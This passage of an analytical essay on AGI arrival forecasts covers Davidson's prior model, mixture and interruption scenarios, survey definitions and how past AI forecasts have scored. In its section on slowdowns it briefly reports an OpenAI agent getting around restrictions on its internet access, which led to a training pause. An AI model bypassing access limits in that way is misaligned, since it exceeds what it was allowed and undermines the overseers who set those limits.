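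Because HLMI includes every task, even physical ones, a forecaster could expect machines to match people at all desk work by 2035 and still doubt that HLMI will arrive this century, because robots might remain poor at plumbing or surgery. The usual reply is that millions of artificial engineers would improve robots quickly. Building factories and testing robots in the real world would still take time, but it's hard to see why it should take 65 years.

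Some sceptics list everything that AGI would require, such as new algorithms, enough chips, cheap robots and no war, and then multiply the probabilities. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%. The calculation is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people tend to underestimate how much one success helps the next. If researchers find the right algorithms, for example, investors will probably pay for the chips. The method also works best for a near deadline. A step that hasn't succeeded by 2040 can still succeed by 2080, so a low probability for 2040 is weak evidence about 2100.

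### What past technologies suggest

In *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks when someone should expect AGI if they know only that people have been trying to build it since 1956 and have not succeeded. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He deliberately leaves out evidence about how close current systems are.

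In its simplest version, the model treats each year since 1956 as one attempt. Davidson sets the chance of success in the first year by comparison with other ambitious research goals, the rate at which high-impact technologies have appeared, and similar reference classes. He considers values from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 reasonable and often uses 1 in 300. Each failure then lowers the estimate, because it is some evidence that the problem is hard. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of success after n failed years is

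1 / (300 + n)

This estimate starts with a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year and lowers it after each year without AGI. After 70 such years, the chance for 2027 is 1 in 370, or 0.27%. If AGI has still not arrived by the start of 2060, the chance for that year is 1 in 403. Multiplying the yearly chances of non-arrival from 2027 to 2099 gives 369/442, or about an 83% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2100. Starting from 1 in 100 instead gives 70%, and starting from 1 in 1,000 gives 94%.

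Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, and they have far more computers, so calendar years may be the wrong unit for counting attempts. Davidson therefore also counts attempts by the amount of research and by the amount of computing power. If either grows rapidly, many attempts fall within a few years, which raises the near-term probability. After weighing the different versions, he gave central estimates of 8% for arrival by 2036 and about 20% by 2100, which leaves roughly 80% for later or never.

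Davidson offers this figure only as a starting point that forecasters should revise with evidence, and someone who thinks current systems can do much of people's desk work has a great deal of such evidence. The model mainly shows how much a forecast of early arrival relies on AI's recent achievements. It also explains some long tails, because a forecaster who gives the model a 30% weight and is otherwise certain of AGI by 2040 must still leave a probability of about 25% for the years after 2100.

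### "Soon, or else much later"

A forecaster can coherently give AGI a 39% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 27% chance of arriving after 2100 if they don't know which of two accounts of AI is correct. For example, they might think there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough, in which case AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, and a 60% chance that something essential is missing, in which case the yearly chance is only 1%.

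Suppose there is a 40% probability that current methods are enough to produce AGI, and that the yearly chance of AGI is 20% if they are and 1% if they aren't. The chance of AGI in 2027 is then 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 1%, or 8.6%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2032, the probability that current methods are enough falls to about 16%, because sufficient methods would have had a good chance of producing it by then. The yearly chance of AGI falls to about 4%. After 15 years without AGI, these figures are about 3% and 1.5%.

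| | Start of 2027 | Start of 2033 | Start of 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that current methods are enough | 40% | 16% | 3% |
| Chance of arrival in the coming year | 8.6% | 4.0% | 1.5% |

The resulting median is 2046, with 29% of the probability after 2100. Each account has a constant yearly chance of AGI, so the combined yearly chance falls only because every year without AGI is evidence for the less promising account. Learning in 2027 that current methods are enough would move the median to 2030 and remove almost all of the probability after 2100. Learning that they are not enough would move the median to 2095 and raise the probability after 2100 to 48%.

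People who expect early arrival can argue that the yearly chance of AGI should stay well above 1% after 2032. Even if current methods fall short of AGI, they may produce systems that do a large part of AI research, and those systems could find the missing idea within a few years. A sceptic has to explain why such systems would not help enough to find that idea. One possible answer is that they speed up work on known approaches but are poor at inventing new ones.

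The dispute can be partly tested. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who expects a long wait should reconsider if AI systems complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or if they automate more than half of AI research. Their report doesn't suggest an equivalent test for people who expect AGI soon, but the calculation above provides one. If nothing like AGI exists by the early 2030s, those people should move much of their probability past the middle of the century rather than just shift the whole curve a few years later.

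### Forecasts that assume full speed

The arrival date depends on what governments, companies and armies allow researchers to do, as well as on what researchers can do. All the arguments above leave out the first factor, as do many forecasts of early arrival. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. One forecast in that work gave superhuman AI programmers roughly a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

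It is useful to assume that no ban, war or other disaster will stop AI development when estimating how soon AGI could come, but this can leave out almost all of the probability of arrival after 2100. Suppose that, without such an interruption, AGI has an 11% chance of arriving each year from 2027. The median is then 2032, and the probability of arrival after 2100 is almost zero. Adding a 10% chance that an interruption prevents AGI for the rest of the century moves the median only one year, to 2033, but raises the probability after 2100 to 10%.

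A temporary halt has the opposite effect. If every developer stopped throughout the 2030s and then resumed as before, the median of the same curve would move from 2032 to 2042, but the probability of arrival after 2100 would still be less than 0.1%. That probability therefore depends much less on the chance of a short pause than on the chance of a block that lasts for generations.

Events in 2026 made some kind of slowdown easier to imagine. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

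Curi, Mills and Fried's *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then also asked for help in slowing the whole industry. According to Business Today's *Machine vs. man* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI publicly agreed that AI development must slow down, and worried investors began selling shares. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said a slowdown would not happen.

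A pause of a few weeks at one company hardly changes any of the dates above. But developers held back training they were technically able to run, so they were no longer working "as fast as technically feasible". Some researchers also support wider restrictions. In the Cybernews poll, 39.2% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems, another 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

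None of this shows that a block lasting until 2100 is likely. It would have to cover every country able to build large data centres and survive several changes of government, while computing power became cheaper and the knowledge spread. Forecasters who think such a block is nearly impossible can ignore it, but those who give it a 10% chance must put at least 10% of their probability after 2100, however fast they think the technology is moving.

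Timeline surveys differ in how much of the risk from disruptions such as wars and bans they include. The HLMI question tells respondents to assume no major disruptions, but LEAP's question, as the Forecasting Research Institute describes it, does not, so its 20% for later or never can include that risk. Comparing that 20% with the tail of a forecast that assumes uninterrupted progress would exaggerate how much the forecasters disagree about the technology.

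### What a looser definition does

The definition of AGI can change a forecast as much as any of these arguments. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. This definition does not specify how many tasks count as a wide range, require physical work, or limit cost.

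| When AGI will arrive | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Later, or another answer | 30.1% |
| It cannot be built | 3.9% |

The poll's median answer was three to five years, or between late 2029 and late 2031. Portfolio reports pooled medians of 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL from AI Impacts' latest survey, which predates the poll by less than two years. Researchers may well have changed their minds in that time, but a machine that matches a trained person at many tasks is also a much easier target than HLMI.

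Another question in the poll shows the effect of the definition more directly. When Cybernews asked about superintelligence, a system well above the best human experts in a wide range of fields, only 5.9% of respondents thought it already existed. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a breakthrough, compared with just over half for AGI. The same people answered both questions in the same week, so a change of opinion or sample can't explain the difference. Alliancy takes the belief that AGI already exists as a sign that researchers still disagree about what the term means.

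LEAP's results also suggest that people distinguish AGI from AI's wider effects. On average, its experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will be at least as important as agriculture, which covers the top two levels of the panel's scale. Their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. An average and a median are not strictly comparable, but many panelists apparently expect enormous effects from systems that fall short of the panel's definition of AGI.

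Wording explains only part of the differences between forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find that people who share a definition, have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines. A tighter definition in the Cybernews poll would probably have led many of the 22.3% to choose later dates, but not to agree on one.

The poll's respondents are also a poor sample of AI researchers. The 22.3% is 23 people, and even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 3.9% who think AGI cannot be built are four people. Cybernews included anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI, including unreviewed papers, and Playtech gives no response rate. The poll ran in the first nine days of October, weeks after prominent warnings about AI were widely reported, which may have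 affected who replied and how they answered.

Respondents picked one period, as at AI@50, instead of giving probabilities, so the 3.9% is not the group's estimate of the chance of arrival after 2100 or never. Some respondents (12.7%) thought superintelligence could take more than 25 years to develop, an answer that covers both 2055 and 2155.

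## How the forecasts have fared so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in 2047, or that it has a 20% chance of arriving after 2100. But many of the same people forecast nearer events, such as exam scores, game results and programming feats, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Forecasts of these nearer events made in 2016 were about right on average. Since 2022, forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

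A few early dates for human-level AI have also passed. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 10% chance by 2022, and the 2016 pooled curve gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025. No machine met either definition in time. This is only weak evidence against the forecasters, who had given this outcome a 90% chance. Someone who had given human-level AI a 1% chance would have given this outcome 99%, which is too close to 90% to show who was the better forecaster.

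### The AI Impacts milestones

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when various narrow tasks will be feasible for AI. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with the years AI first did the tasks, as far as he could judge in 2023.

| Task | 2016 median answer | 2016 pooled median | 2022 median answer | Year achieved |
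|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2050 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

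The pooled medians come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the 2016 medians are from respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities.

Alexander is especially impressed by the essay forecast, which was exactly right by one method of averaging, though the pooled curve for the same task was about three years late. Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judged that AI had not written a good enough essay by February 2023. The two scorers agree on the other 31 tasks.

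Levermore counted 10 of the 32 milestones as met, and estimated that the 2016 respondents had expected about 9. He also calculated the respondents' Brier score, which is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Multiplying all their expected times by 1.5 would have raised the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have raised it to 0.29.

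The researchers were therefore about right on the overall pace but less accurate about which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and slower at games and robotics. Giving every milestone the same 28% chance (9 out of 32) would have scored about 0.22. Levermore rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, which he thinks made their score 5% to 10% worse, so they probably did slightly better than this baseline.

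The 2022 respondents did much worse. According to Alexander, who was writing in 2023, nine of the 32 milestones arrived earlier than their median dates. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median was 2024. Eight of the nine came before the year by which respondents had given them a 10% chance of arriving. If those 10% years had been well chosen, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early.

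Some of these errors concerned milestones that had already been reached. In 2022, respondents expected it would take five years for a poker program to beat top professionals, but one had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey closed, met five other milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Researchers who work on one narrow problem may not follow the rest of the field.

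The largest error may turn out to be in mathematics. In 2016, researchers expected AI to succeed at the Putnam contest in the 2050s and to produce publishable mathematics research even later. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2025, and the FrontierMath score that Todd reported for September 2026 is stronger evidence of mathematical ability. The 2016 Putnam forecast is probably more than two decades too late. The 2022 survey's Putnam forecast of 2027 looks much better.

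In 2016, the median forecast was 2026 for nine of the tasks still open in 2023, including running a five-kilometre race faster than the best humans and assembling any LEGO set. Scoring the forecasts again would add a good deal to the evidence on robotics, where the old forecasts were too early.

### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about AI's results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

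| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores at once. The misses are therefore better read as a single error: both groups underestimated the pace of progress in language models, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

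The Olympiad result is also a slightly unfair test, because a question about when something will first happen can resolve early only if the event comes early. Early successes are therefore over-represented among the date questions that can be scored so far. The three benchmark questions are better evidence because they were about the score at a given time.

Forecasters greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. On the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

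### LEAP's first results

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and its panelists had already seen ChatGPT and its successors. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore far too low, and the 2030 forecast came true about five years early.

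The institute takes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader commenting under its post is more cautious, because the set has only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and according to the comment, no earlier model had solved more than one. But the top four earlier models had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 raised the number solved by at least one AI by only two. The commenter concludes that the jump exaggerates the overall improvement in AI.

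The panel also forecast METR's record for the longest software task that AI completes with 80% reliability, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

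The public's median was already too low by then. For the experts' median to be right, the record could rise by only about 10% in the remaining eight months. If it doubled just once a year, it would end 2026 at almost five hours. The final figure is not yet known, but the record cannot fall, so if the experts' median is wrong, it is likely to be another underestimate.

Metaculus has a longer record. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The community's forecasts beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 points on the AI questions. The AI questions may have been harder, or the participants may have known less about AI.

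### Predictions before the surveys

Older predictions of human-level AI have a poor reputation, largely because so many of their dates have passed. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions made since 1950. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever decade it was made in. Platt's law is the similar observation that forecasters always put AI about 30 years away. Alexander suggests that such a date lets forecasters sound hopeful without naming current research that will succeed soon, and that they will probably have retired before anyone can check.

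Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found a spreadsheet error, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged, behind another of their findings, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. The error did not affect the clustering, but the clustering is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. Someone who always gives human-level AI a 3% chance of arriving in the coming year will always have a median date about 23 years away, without making any error of logic.

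The recent surveys do not fit the old pattern of a constant wait. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Forecasts for narrow tasks came closer to the pattern. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, whereas a constant wait would have moved it six years later.

### Do missed benchmarks mean earlier arrival?

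The case for moving the whole distribution earlier is that if forecasters keep underestimating AI progress over one to five years, they have probably underestimated its pace generally, and their later dates depend on the same pace. They also made these errors after earlier ones should have taught them to expect faster progress. Forecasters who expected progress in mathematics, programming and task length to be slower than it was should suspect that 2050 is too late as well.

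Researchers' forecasts for individual tasks have not moved in step with their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues could compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in the recent surveys, even though the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved only one year earlier for the average task, but 13 years earlier for HLMI. Researchers therefore did not bring their HLMI forecasts forward mainly because they expected the listed tasks much sooner.

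There is also no good evidence that people who forecast the near future well are better at forecasting the distant future. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that it is so far little help in deciding whose long-term views to trust. That test covered risks, but AI Impacts and LEAP could run the same one on arrival dates, because each has asked its respondents about both near-term milestones and human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues also asked their respondents about both in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

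If accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks does carry over to AGI, however, the domain experts deserve more weight than the superforecasters. They gave the four test results an average probability about 2.5 times as high. If the four results are counted as one piece of evidence, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now give the experts 2.5 times the weight. On the 2022 question about Bostrom, this raises the combined probability of AGI by 2050 from 33% to 39% and lowers the probability of arrival after 2100 from 19% to about 16%. Even the experts' forecasts alone give a 13% probability of arrival after 2100, though only five experts answered that question.

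Another difficulty is the risk of counting the same evidence twice. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 Olympiad result realised potential that was already visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released before the contest, could solve one medium-difficulty problem given four attempts, and came fairly close on two easier ones. The missed forecast from 2022 reflected what people believed then, so anyone who had since followed such models and moved their dates earlier had little reason to do so again when the medals were announced.

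The main objection is that AI improves faster on benchmarks than at useful work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly than most in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by having experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to more than 70% in the summer of 2025. This rise is steadier than the jump on LiveCodeBench Pro, which gives the objection some support.

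If the steady rise in success rates continues, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed at 88% to 97% of attempts on most text-based tasks by 2030. Success here means "minimally sufficient quality", and they chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so the result doesn't cover work such as surgery or plumbing. A system that fails at one task in ten may also be hard to leave unsupervised. But anyone who expects desk work to be automated only after 2100 now has to explain why such a steady trend would stop.

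Slow adoption is a weaker argument for arrival after 2100 than people often assume. The AI Impacts and LEAP definitions don't require anyone to use the machines, so hospitals could refuse them for 50 years without directly delaying the date. Adoption matters indirectly, because companies that earn little from AI will have less to spend on improving it.

Robotics is a better argument, at least for HLMI and FAOL, which include physical work. The 2016 forecasts were too early for laundry and too late for writing code. A forecaster who learns from both errors should move the date for desk work earlier and perhaps the date for everything else later. HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the tasks that take longest to automate. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, so its 20% needs another explanation.

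Faster progress would reduce that 20% by an amount that depends on the reason for it. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a constant 2.2% chance each year from 2026, which matches the LEAP experts' median of about 2057 and their 20% after 2100. A second forecaster also gives 20% to arrival after 2100, but 15 of those percentage points are for the possibility that something blocks AGI all century, however well AI does on tests. Now suppose both raise their yearly chance of AGI, assuming nothing blocks it, to one and a half times their earlier estimate.

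| | Median before | Median after | After 2100, before | After 2100, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 2057 | 2047 | 20% | 8% |
| 15% chance of a block all century | 2049 | 2042 | 20% | 16% |

After the same news, the first forecaster's probability of arrival after 2100 falls by more than half, while the second's barely changes. This is one way medians can move by years while the probability of arrival after 2100 stays almost the same. The surveys do not record which kind of forecaster is more common.

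### What could shrink the probability after 2100

If AGI arrives in 2045, that will not show that a forecaster was wrong to give a 20% chance of arrival after 2100. If 20% is the right number, AGI should arrive by 2100 in four out of five such cases. A forecaster who gave only 5% would have done slightly better, having put 95% rather than 80% on what happened. If AGI has still not arrived in 2095, the question will stay open for a few more years. Checking whether 20% was right would require many similar forecasts with known results, but there is only one century to observe.

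Evidence can still change the probability long before then. It does so to the extent that it would be more likely in a future where AGI comes this century than in one where it does not. If the first kind of future produces some result with probability a and the second with probability b, a prior of 20% becomes

0.2b / (0.2b + 0.8a)

A record score on another programming benchmark by 2035 might have a 90% chance if AGI comes this century and an 80% chance if it doesn't, because sceptics also expect AI to keep improving on tests. Seeing one would lower the probability of no AGI this century only from 20% to about 18%. If the corresponding chances for AI that carries out open-ended research without supervision were 50% and 10%, seeing it would lower that probability from 20% to about 5%.

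AI researchers name evidence of the second kind when asked what would change their minds. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), large gains in researchers' own productivity, such as a tenfold increase, came up three times. Several people also pointed to the growing length of tasks that AI can complete. Two thought it would be a sign if companies began keeping their best models for internal use, though outsiders might then be slow to see the strongest evidence.

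The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. If AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%, presumably for the superforecasters. Even then, they would think such a speed-up unlikely, perhaps because it takes a long time to find out whether a new algorithm helps.

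For HLMI, success in research would have to carry over to robots that can wire a house or operate on a patient. Neither result would do much to reassure a forecaster worried about a ban or a war, though decades of stable politics might. The next scheduled test is in 2030, the first date in the tournament's question about whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would by then, and domain experts gave 9%. Since both groups expect him not to, that outcome would be almost no evidence about arrival after 2100. If he does, the probability of arrival after 2100 will fall to zero and the experts' forecast will look much better.
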